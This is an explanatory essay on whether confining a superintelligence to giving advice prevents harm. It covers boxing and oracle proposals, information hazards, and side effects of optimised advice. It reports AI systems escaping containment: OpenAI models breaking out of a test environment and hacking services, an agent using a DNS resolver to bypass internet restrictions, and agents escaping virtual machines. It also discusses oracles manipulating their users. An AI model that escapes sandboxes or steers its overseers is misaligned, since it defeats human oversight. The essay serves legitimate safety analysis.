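# Whether a superintelligence that can only give advice could still do harm

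## What it means to confine a superintelligence to answers or theory

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human thinkers in nearly every field. Nobody has built one. Researchers who expect one to be built often fear that it will be misaligned, meaning that its aims will differ from those its makers and users intend, and that people will be unable to stop it. One of the oldest proposals for avoiding this is to restrict what the system can do rather than change its aims. Its makers give it no robots, bank account or internet connection. They ask it questions or set it to work on theory, and decide for themselves what to do with the results.

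The objection, nearly as old as the proposal, is that people ask for advice in order to act on it, so the answers still change the world, sometimes in ways that nobody notices when following them. How much confinement protects us therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from the system's own ability to act and how much comes from its advice.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

A box is a set of barriers that lets a system affect the world only through a permitted output channel. An oracle is a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. The reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, credits the name "oracle" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

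In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the oracle with two other kinds of system. A genie carries out a command by whatever steps it selects, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own goals without waiting for commands. If a health ministry faced an outbreak, an oracle would tell it which vaccine design was most likely to work. A genie told to end the outbreak would set up the factory, make the vaccine and ship it. A sovereign might start before the ministry knew there was an outbreak. An oracle's outputs take effect only through a person, whereas a genie's user approves the task but never sees most of the steps.

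An oracle can work much like a genie, depending on how people use its answers. Suppose the ministry asks its oracle for a computer program to manage the whole vaccination campaign, then runs the program without reading it. The ministry now has something very like a genie, even though the oracle hasn't changed, because the person's only remaining role is to start the program.

The terms "agent" and "tool AI" describe how a system arrives at its outputs, regardless of the channel it sends them through. An agent selects outputs for their effects. A tool AI computes and displays information for a person to use and pursues no goal of its own, much as a route planner works out the options and shows the quickest, but leaves the driving to a person. An oracle can be either. One that picks the answer most likely to make its users do a certain thing is an agent with a single narrow channel, while one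 that works out the most accurate answer and stops is closer to a tool. Users see text on a screen in both cases and may not be able to tell which kind they have.

The Alignment Forum entry describes a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, based on a draft by Daniel Dewey, that separates oracles with goals from oracles without them. Muehlhauser divides those without goals into advisors, which compute what people ought to do; question-answerers, which combine data with a specific question; and predictors, which turn a body of data into a probability distribution over future data. Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that estimates probabilities and has no stake in outcomes, is a recent attempt at an oracle without goals. According to the entry, an oracle with goals is not causally isolated from the world, since questions go in and answers come out, so it is safe only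 if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. That inference is too quick because it assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system can have a deep impact through any channel, however narrow, an assumption that defenders of confinement deny.

### Degrees of confinement

Proposals differ in how much output they allow from the box. The loosest only removes tools and network access, so the system cannot browse, send messages or run programs outside the box. It may still write anything to its operators, at any length and without being asked, including programs for them to run and blueprints for them to build.

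A stricter rule allows only answers. The system, an oracle in the ordinary sense, produces output when somebody asks it something and then stops.

An even stricter limit lets the system only pick from a list of answers that people wrote beforehand, which makes it a low-bandwidth oracle. A choice among sixteen vaccine candidates conveys four bits of information, because four yes-or-no choices can single out one of sixteen. In Bostrom's limiting case, the oracle accepts only yes-or-no questions and replies with a single bit, or a few more if it also states its confidence.

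The strictest proposals let the system state and prove theorems or set out general scientific theories, but not say anything about a particular person, market or country. This restriction is hard to rank against the others because it limits what the system can talk about, whereas a fixed list of answers limits how much it can say. A proof that runs to hundreds of pages can convey far more information than a choice among sixteen answers. Theory counts as strictest because its users give up the most, since a system that deals only in theorems cannot tell the ministry which vaccine to order.

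Developers can also combine degrees of confinement. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell recommended that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constraints on its answers, rather than a general-purpose agent.

### Where the proposal came from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Under this condition, people would rely on the machine for advice about its own control, the subject on which a misaligned adviser would have most reason to mislead them.

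The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler later argued that people could confine such machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine their results and use them safely. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), described this as Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Vinge asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring freedom. At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take a little over five minutes of the masters' time.

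Thinking faster than its masters gives Vinge's prisoner more time to search for advice that they will follow and that will also free it. But such advice may not exist, and masters who know the danger can decline to act on whatever they do not understand. Vinge would probably have replied that the analogy understates the masters' disadvantage. He called a mind that merely thinks fast "weak superhumanity", and expected that "strong superhumanity", which differs in quality as well as speed, would be profoundly different and hard to describe. His prisoner also wants to get out, a situation that Eliezer Yudkowsky later staged as a role-play between two people. But advice that people follow has effects even if the prisoner never escapes.

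Vinge also objected to building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition among people would favour the more dangerous version. Such competition is also a reason to doubt that people will keep a superintelligence confined, though it doesn't suggest that confinement would fail if they did.

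In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the strictest form of confinement. Developers might create their systems inside a simulated world and let no information pass from that world into ours, which would make the singularity "leakproof". Chalmers argues that a system that leaks nothing is of no use to anyone, and that even observing it lets out information that begins to affect the observers. Developers who want any benefit from the system must therefore let some information through, though they can choose which.

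Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom then examined oracles at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They discussed physical security, the difficulty of programming a system to only answer questions, ways of measuring its accuracy, and the human psychological weaknesses it might exploit to manipulate the people who talk to it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous. The Alignment Forum entry says an oracle is "probably" safer, which is slightly stronger than the paper's "might".

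### The case for confinement

Stated as an argument, the reasoning behind these proposals runs roughly as follows.

1. The system affects the world only through its answers.
2. Nothing follows from an answer until a person chooses to act on it.
3. People can recognise and refuse answers that would do harm.
4. So the system can do no harm that people have not knowingly accepted.

If the premises hold, a superintelligence can cause harm only when someone decides to act on its answer, and that person could have foreseen the harm and refused. But premise 3 is only that people *can* recognise a harmful answer, while the conclusion requires that they actually do. A tired official who misses a flaw they could have spotted has not knowingly accepted the harm. Defenders of confinement therefore need the stronger claim that people will catch harmful answers in practice.

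The argument is appealing largely because it assumes nothing about the system's aims. On this view, a misaligned oracle would do no damage as long as its users discarded its bad answers. Developers could then use a superintelligence before anyone had worked out how to give it the right aims, and could even ask it for help with that problem. A sovereign would need the right aims from the start, because it acts on them.

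Premise 1 is a claim about engineering, and laboratories could not rely on it in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The rest of the argument is more interesting if one grants Premise 1, because a leak is an objection only to a particular box, and a better box would prevent the leak. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about people, and they could be false even if the box were perfect.

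Premise 2 assumes that an answer has no effect until somebody uses it. That fits a vaccine design better than a public forecast, which can change people's behaviour just by being published. The argument depends mostly on premise 3. To recognise a harmful answer, people have to trace its consequences far enough to find the harm, yet they consult a superintelligence because it can trace consequences further than they can. People who do recognise the harm may still feel unable to refuse the answer, for example because they expect a rival to accept it.

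Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not establish that an oracle is safe. It is compatible with any harm that people knowingly accept, such as harm from a weapon that a government asked the oracle to design. It also does not distinguish the people who accept a risk from the people who bear it. A ministry may knowingly take a risk by acting on an answer without the agreement of the villagers who would be harmed.

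### Laboratories' practice in 2026

The first widely used chatbots worked much like oracles, in that a user asked a question and got text back. Developers then gave them tools, and systems that can launch and monitor experiments do far more than give answers. OpenAI (2025) presented o3 and o4-mini as its first reasoning models able to use and combine every tool in ChatGPT, including web search and running Python code on uploaded files. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents, working on their own, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are the company's own measurements, and they vary a good deal with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved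 writing code for running and serving models.

In September 2026 OpenAI briefly pulled back from letting its most capable models use tools. It had been training an agent on a search task in an environment that was supposed to contain a stored copy of the web and have no live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September the agent found that the environment's domain-name resolver, which turns site names into addresses, could reach the public internet. The agent used the resolver to pass questions to an outside chatbot. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged an alert. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", where inference means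 running a model to get output.

Read literally, that wording allowed only running the models without tools. On this reading, OpenAI had for a few days limited its most capable models to roughly what an oracle does. This was an emergency measure taken after OpenAI found a hole in its network controls, and it did not test whether people can judge a superintelligence's answers. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

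The September pause lasted eleven days. OpenAI resumed training and inference on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It now trains its frontier models in what it calls an "offline world", a cached version of the web with no connection to live sites. In its own tests, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, but they found ways out of virtual machines, the simulated computers that keep programs apart from the host. METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

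These measures confine the models more tightly but still let them act as agents. ETV Bharat reports that the models keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments in the offline environment. They gain more access when training ends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes using sandboxes during research, then relying on alignment tests and close monitoring once the company deploys a model internally. A Chinese-language account, ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, adds that staff can then give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI acknowledges the added risk. The company has also invited outsiders to check the safeguards it relies on at this stage. Apollo Research, one of the four firms in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, will examine whether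 models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the existing safeguards would detect it.

In an essay published on 30 November, OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises their argument that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. This matters more for premise 3 than for premise 1, since people who cannot follow a system's reasoning are badly placed to judge its advice, however it is confined. The essay's proposed criteria for the first capability threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

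## People as the means by which advice takes effect

Premise 2 of the case for confinement is that an answer has no effect until a person chooses to act on it. This is true of most advice, and it is why an oracle looks much safer than a sovereign. But people are also how advice takes effect. An oracle that cannot build a vaccine factory can describe one to a ministry, which then builds it. How much protection the need for human action provides depends on what happens after the ministry receives the answer and before it builds the factory.

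### From a question to a consequence

Suppose an official at the health ministry asks its oracle how to end the outbreak. The oracle answers, the official believes the answer, the minister decides to act on it, staff carry out the decision, and consequences follow. The advice's effect can shrink or grow at each stage.

An official who forgets to mention that clinics in the worst-hit province have no refrigeration will get an answer that doesn't suit the country. An official who asks an open question, such as what the ministry should do next, gives the oracle far more influence than one who asks which of three vaccines works best. The answer may be vague, list one good option among five poor ones, or be a finished program that staff only have to run.

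Officials who cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning may not believe its advice, though persuasive wording or a run of correct answers makes them more likely to accept it. If a ministry publishes the resulting plan, forty other ministries may believe it too. People then decide whether to act, and budgets, laws or colleagues' objections can stop them, but a single signature may also commit fifty million people to the plan.

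Carrying out an oracle's advice takes skill, materials and time, and the attempt can fall short when a factory spoils a batch or a clinic runs out of needles. But capable staff fill in steps missing from the advice, so a good organisation can achieve more than the oracle spelled out. The results also affect people who never saw the advice. A vaccine protects the neighbours of those who take it, and a harmful product can hurt people who had no say in approving it.

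Losses at successive steps compound. If advice has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps from question to consequence, and the steps are independent, it has its intended effect about a third of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 95% of the time. An adviser can therefore become much more influential by asking better questions and giving clearer instructions, without knowing anything more about vaccines. These losses affect good and bad advice alike, since a shortage of needles prevents both helpful and harmful injections.

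Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), measured the losses at the early stages. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them which conditions might be involved and how urgently to seek care. Some participants consulted one of three language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, depending on the model. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and did worse than those without one.

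In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out some necessary information. Across the whole experiment, the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. People's own final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%. The models' answers were also unreliable. Two people described the symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

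Bean and colleagues collected these data in 2024 from volunteers who imagined an illness and consulted models that developers have long since surpassed. A better adviser could avoid much of the loss they found. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a superintelligence could do the same. It could also give one clear recommendation instead of several. Although the experiment is good evidence that a model's knowledge does not automatically reach the person using it, it gives little reason to expect that users' mistakes would make a far more capable system's advice less effective.

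*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in Kenya that measured how AI advice affected small businesses. The researchers recruited 640 business owners and randomly gave some of them a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the others ordinary business guides. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the average user received nearly two dozen suggestions in total. The researchers then surveyed the owners' revenues and profits.

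They could not detect any average effect. According to the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made owners whose businesses had been struggling perform nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Otis and colleagues found that struggling owners were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which helps some businesses but loses money for others. Stronger owners chose suggestions that suited their circumstances, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation rests on an exploratory analysis of messages and survey replies, so it is less certain than the difference in performance.

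David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access". If he is right, human choice is a weak safeguard for the people who most need advice. The assistant had no hostile purpose, and the struggling owners acted in good faith and were free to reject its suggestion to cut prices. On average, they still ended up worse off than they would have been if they had not asked for advice.

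### The freedom to ignore advice

A defender of confinement can still point out that nobody has to follow an oracle's advice. The ministry can delete the vaccine plan, and the oracle cannot carry it out alone. An owner in Kenya who cut prices made a mistake, but it was the owner's own decision.

The usual reply is that nobody would spend a fortune building an oracle only to ignore its advice. This shows that people will follow some of the advice, but not that they will follow the harmful advice. A ministry could accept the vaccine plan and refuse everything else the oracle proposed. The freedom to ignore advice protects people to the extent that they ignore the harmful advice, so the argument depends on premise 3, that people can recognise an answer that would do harm.

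Competition makes an oracle's advice harder to refuse. Suppose two firms start at the same size, but one follows an oracle's advice and grows by 10% a year while the other ignores it and grows by 5%. After fifteen years, the first firm is twice as large as the second. It can buy its rival or hire away its staff, and other firms will copy it. Over time, a growing share of the economy belongs to firms that follow oracles, even if nobody decided that oracles were trustworthy.

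This argument assumes that following the advice is profitable, which it was not on average in Kenya. There, competition would have favoured owners who chose well among the assistant's suggestions over owners who followed them all. But choosing matters less as the adviser improves. If nearly every suggestion is profitable, a firm that stops to examine each one mostly loses time. A misaligned oracle that wanted people to follow it would therefore have reason to give excellent advice on whatever its users could measure quickly. Firms that trusted it would then outcompete those that didn't, even if its advice also caused harm that appeared only years later or fell on outsiders.

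Some institutions can wait before they decide. A ministry planning hospitals for 2050 can probably put off its decision for five years, though one facing an outbreak cannot. Bostrom (2011) argued in *Information Hazards* that a country with a large lead may do better to slow down even in military competition, where the pressure to move first seems strongest. Its inventions leak, so it may be unable to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemies. If so, inventing faster only brings both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive, without lengthening the lead. A secure leader should then advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

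By the same reasoning, the owner of the only oracle could leave most of its answers unused while people studied them. But the owner would have to know that no rival was about to build another oracle, and rivals have strong reasons to hide their progress. The owner would also have to accept the harm caused by delay, or make others accept it, such as the deaths of patients while a ministry examines a cure. And if an economy comes to depend on an oracle, its owner may no longer dare to turn it off.

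Waiting also helps little unless people can use the time to check whether the advice is good. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to *Thinking Inside the Box*, proposes asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then thoroughly testing a random sample of the answers. The testers would draw the sample after the oracle had answered, so that it could not behave differently on the questions they meant to check. If a thousand sampled answers all passed, the true error rate would very probably be below 0.3%.

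Checking a random sample of answers offers reassurance about ordinary mistakes, but much less about an oracle that answers honestly almost every time. If one answer in a million is a trap, a random sample of a thousand has about one chance in a thousand of including it. The method also rules out questions that people could never solve, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a superintelligence.

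An institution with a secure lead and no urgent problem can resist the pressure to follow advice, at least for a while. Most firms and governments are not in that position, and those that are may not know when that changes.

### Advice put to deliberate harm

The people discussed so far wanted the promised results of the advice they followed. Others will want an oracle's help to do harm, and the case for confinement does not rule this out even if all three of its premises are true.

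Defenders of oracles sometimes argue that an oracle has the advantage of not needing to share anybody's values. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* explains that groups with opposed politics could all agree that a safe oracle would stay in its box and answer accurately. For such an oracle, the paper says, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi "is not relevant". This would make an oracle easier to specify than an agent, since nobody has to settle whose values to program into it, but the oracle would also serve either man equally well.

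Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that the first group to own an oracle would gain immense power. An army or a trading firm, for example, gains most from superhuman advice while its opponents have none. The owners could do harm even if they only wanted to win and to stop others from building an oracle of their own.

Even an oracle that never lies can be dangerous in this way. Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He called the risk from specific details, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon, a data hazard. An idea hazard can arise without specific details, because a general principle can be enough for a skilled developer, and showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard can arise even from public facts, because an enemy has to search through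 many ways to do harm to find the best one, and anything that points to it shortens the search.

Restricting an oracle to short answers works best against data hazards, since a blueprint takes many pages. It works less well against idea hazards. If a government asks whether a new kind of weapon could work, a one-bit "yes" may be enough for it to start a programme. Attention hazards are even harder to control, because defenders create them themselves. If a ministry asks for its country's worst weakness in order to repair it, the answer would be just as useful to an attacker.

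An oracle might avoid this problem if it could give advice that helps defenders and is no use to attackers. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked whether such advice exists. In their opening example, they told Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, and it refused. When they said instead that they feared a coworker would do this to them, and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics with sample phrases, which a bully could get by sending the same message.

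Mattsson and colleagues' main result is a proof about a single contest between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both sides know the rules and see the adviser's advice, and the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender. The proof shows that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also always lets the attacker work out his.

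Suppose a defender can guard either a bridge or a port, and always repels an attack on the place she guards. If she guards the port and the attacker chooses the bridge, she still repels him half the time, but if she guards the bridge and he chooses the port, he always succeeds. Her best strategy is to choose at random, guarding the bridge one time in three, which repels two-thirds of attacks whichever place he attacks.

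Suppose the attacker reads this advice. He learns that her best strategy mixes both options, so his must make them equally good for her, since otherwise she would use only the better one. Let *q* be the probability that he attacks the bridge. Guarding the bridge then succeeds with probability *q*, and guarding the port with probability *q*/2 + (1 − *q*), or 1 − *q*/2. These are equal when *q* is two-thirds, so he should attack the bridge two times in three.

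The attacker could have done this without help if there were only two sites. When there are thousands of possible deployments, the hard part is finding out which ones belong in the mix. The attacker can learn this from the defender's strategy, and then he only has to solve a set of simultaneous equations. The result therefore matters only if finding the mix is harder than solving the equations, since otherwise the attacker would not need the advice. Most computer scientists believe that it is harder, but nobody has proved it.

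The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that an adviser that gives defenders complete help in every contest must also give attackers complete help in every contest. An adviser could still help defenders more than attackers by giving less than complete help. In another of the paper's examples, the world is in one of four equally likely states. Knowing the state helps only the defender in two states and only the attacker in the other two. If the adviser always announces the state, each side still wins half the time. If it announces the state only when this helps the defender, she wins three-quarters of the time.

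The theorem also assumes that the adviser cannot tell attackers from defenders. Developers could vet users before giving them access, or the adviser could ask questions that a genuine defender would find easier to answer, but an attacker can lie, and can behave well for several conversations before asking for what he really wants. Developers could instead make the advice less precise for everyone, but Mattsson and colleagues note that market pressure discourages this because honest customers want the best answer they can get.

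Another result in the paper bears on premise 2, because it shows that an oracle can change what people do before it answers any question. An attacker who does not know whether a defender is strong or weak makes a limited attack. The defender then acquires an adviser that knows her strength, shares her aims and can prove what it says in public. If she is strong, the adviser will announce it to deter the attacker. The attacker therefore takes silence to mean that she is weak, and launches a major attack. With the payoffs in the paper, acquiring the adviser lowers the defender's average result from 2 to −3.5. When the defender is weak, the adviser's presence makes the attack worse even though it has given no answer and nobody has followed any advice. The numbers are artificial, and the problem would disappear if the adviser could commit in advance to saying nothing.

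### Whether attackers can carry out what they learn

Someone who obtains dangerous advice still has to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help with that step. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on biology tasks, chosen because the skills have both beneficial and harmful uses. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

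Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people (6.6%) who had only the internet. Knowing more did not make many beginners competent at laboratory work. Participants in both groups named YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show techniques that text can only describe. The models also made frequent mistakes on a task that required detailed analysis.

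So few people finished that the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to succeed. Because so few did, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results across tasks after the trial, they estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that the models lowered the rate, to 2.62. Although the language-model group rarely finished, it was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

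In June 2026, Anthropic gave a more worrying assessment of a later model. It had released the model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two concludes that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemistry and biology. The launch announcement described the danger as the model giving malicious people "information or advice" that they could not have obtained elsewhere.

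The company still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher danger threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. When it assessed the successor, Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic explained that a model crosses this threshold if it can do the work of experts whose scarcity mainly limits the development of such weapons. These are a developer's judgements about its own product, and unlike the trial's findings, they are not based on watching people try to carry out the advice.

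The two findings are compatible because they concern different people. A beginner lacks both knowledge and practical skill, and better answers mainly provide the knowledge. A well-funded organisation already has laboratories and trained staff, so expert judgement may be the main thing it lacks. Anthropic drew this distinction for a weaker model, Sonnet 5. It expected the model to give limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability, but was uncertain how much it might speed up experts.

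The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that a model's score on written tests can overstate what it enables people to do, and that carrying out the work was a serious obstacle for beginners in mid-2025. It doesn't show how large the obstacle would be for experts, or for beginners with more than eight weeks. It also provides little evidence about the rare person who succeeds, who matters more than the average participant if a single success could be catastrophic. The researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the most capable models.

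In those trials, the researchers decided what the participants had to do, and the models could only help them do it. A superintelligence asked for an outcome could choose the method, a difference that no trial with fixed tasks can capture. If its user had clumsy hands, it could look for a plan that needed little dexterity, or one that ordinary contractors could carry out in separate pieces. The difficulty of carrying out a plan would then affect which one it recommended, but might not prevent the outcome.

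Some obstacles would probably remain however good the advice was. A group that wants to do harm still has to buy equipment, pay people and avoid attention for as long as the work takes. Suppliers and police can intervene at any of those points without having read or understood the oracle's answer.

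## Advice that works as asked and has side effects nobody noticed

Premise 3, that people can recognise and refuse harmful answers, can fail even if the oracle has no hostile aims and answers every question as well as it can. Its users could follow an answer, get exactly what they asked for, and cause harm they had not checked for. Police can interfere with people who plan to do harm, but nobody tries to stop a ministry from carrying out a plan that everyone involved believes is good.

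A side effect of advice is a consequence that the question didn't cover and the reader didn't check for. Sometimes the question leaves something out. If the ministry asks how to make fifty million doses of vaccine by spring, the fastest plan may require taking over the country's only insulin plant, and officials who only count doses won't notice the problem. Sometimes the answer relies on a mistaken assumption that nobody checks. For example, the oracle may wrongly assume that the vaccine keeps for a year in its vials, and a trial that uses fresh doses won't reveal the mistake. Other effects appear only late or at scale. A reaction that affects one person in 100,000 probably won't occur in a trial of 30,000 people, but it would affect about 500 people out of fifty million.

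### A refrigerant that passed its tests

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 the engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, looked for a refrigerant that would neither burn nor poison anyone, and found one among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers adopted CFCs for refrigerators during the 1930s, and later for air conditioning, aerosol sprays and foams.

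In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where CFCs go after they leak. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

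The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first only limited production. Later amendments banned it, with a few exemptions, from 1996 in developed countries and from 2010 in the rest.

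Midgley's team asked a sensible question and answered it correctly. Anyone checking their answer in 1930 would have tested whether the gas burned or poisoned animals, and it did neither. The damage depended on chemistry that nobody knew then, and the warning came 44 years after the demonstration. The lack of reactivity that made the gas safe in a kitchen also led to the damage, because it let the gas reach the stratosphere intact.

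The story is partly encouraging, since people found the side effect and stopped it before the worst happened. But they had decades to study a handful of compounds. If a superintelligence supplied hundreds of equally useful inventions a year, people would have much less time to study each one, and they would be using them all at once.

### Why a stronger search makes side effects worse

An adviser that considers more plans will usually find a better one. But if users can see only some of a plan's effects, the same search can also find plans whose unseen effects are worse.

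The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every plan has a measured benefit and a harm hidden from the ministry. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.5, so plans with larger benefits tend to have somewhat larger hidden harms. A hidden harm above 3 counts as a disaster. The oracle looks through some number of plans and recommends the one with the largest measured benefit.

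| Plans searched | Average measured benefit of the chosen plan | Its average hidden cost | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 26% |

If hidden harm and measured benefit have a correlation of 0.5, the chosen plan's hidden harm is on average half its measured benefit. Searching for the plan with the most benefit therefore also increases the hidden harm, even though the search never measures it. The ministry sees only that the best of a million plans has about three times the measured benefit of the best of ten.

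If the correlation is zero, the chance of a disaster stays at about one in 740 however many plans the oracle searches. If it is negative, searching makes disasters rarer. The argument therefore depends on whether large measured benefits tend to come with hidden harms. They might, because drastic plans change more things, including things nobody measures, and a plan can score higher by moving harm to where nobody looks, as the plan that took over the insulin plant did. But good engineering often improves several things together. A purer vaccine, for example, may both protect better and cause fewer reactions. The correlation probably varies a lot between subjects, and the ministry cannot calculate it without measuring the harms that are hidden from it.

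In this example, a stronger search still leaves people better off on average if a unit of hidden cost does as much harm as a unit of benefit does good. The average net gain rises from about 0.8 with ten plans to 2.4 with a million, and it falls only if a unit of hidden cost matters more than twice as much as a unit of benefit. The ministry should worry instead about the 26% chance of a disaster, particularly if it cannot undo the disaster.

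One remedy is for the oracle to pick at random from the best 10% of plans instead of recommending the very best, a design known as a quantilizer. Disasters make up 0.135% of all plans in the example, so even if all of them were among the best 10%, the chance of picking one would be at most 1.35%, whatever the correlation. The average benefit would be about 1.8, compared with 4.9 from the full search. This limit is low only if disasters are rare among the plans the oracle starts with, which is plausible for the kinds of plans people already make but less so for inventions that no person would have thought of.

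The more plans an oracle compares, the more it also tends to overestimate the benefit of the one it recommends. Suppose its estimate of each plan's benefit contains a random error that varies as much as the true benefits do. On average, half of the chosen plan's estimated benefit is then error, because the oracle is more likely to choose plans it has overestimated. The average overestimate is about 1.1 standard deviations with ten plans and 3.4 with a million. A superintelligence would presumably make smaller errors, but it would also search through many more plans.

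### Wishes with unstated conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that people who tried to expose hidden side effects by listing every condition a good plan must meet would never finish the list. He imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a small time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to save his mother from a burning building. He tells the pump to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre as he asked.

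The owner could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. He could add that she must survive, but he would also care whether she was badly burned, whether the rescue traumatised her and whether a firefighter died saving her. Each new condition rules out one bad outcome but leaves others he has not thought of. The explosion never occurred to him because a human rescuer would not consider it. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

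The pump also has an emergency regret button, and the pump strongly avoids any outcome in which the owner presses the button. But a burning beam kills him before he can press it, so the button does not rule out that outcome. Any ministry that judges a plan by the number of complaints has the same weakness, because patients who die can't complain.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to readers who took the essay to mean that a superintelligence could not understand what people value. He wrote that the essay is about how much information it takes to specify human values, and that its example is not an AI. A superintelligent oracle might know that the owner wants his mother alive, but that knowledge might not affect which plan it recommends.

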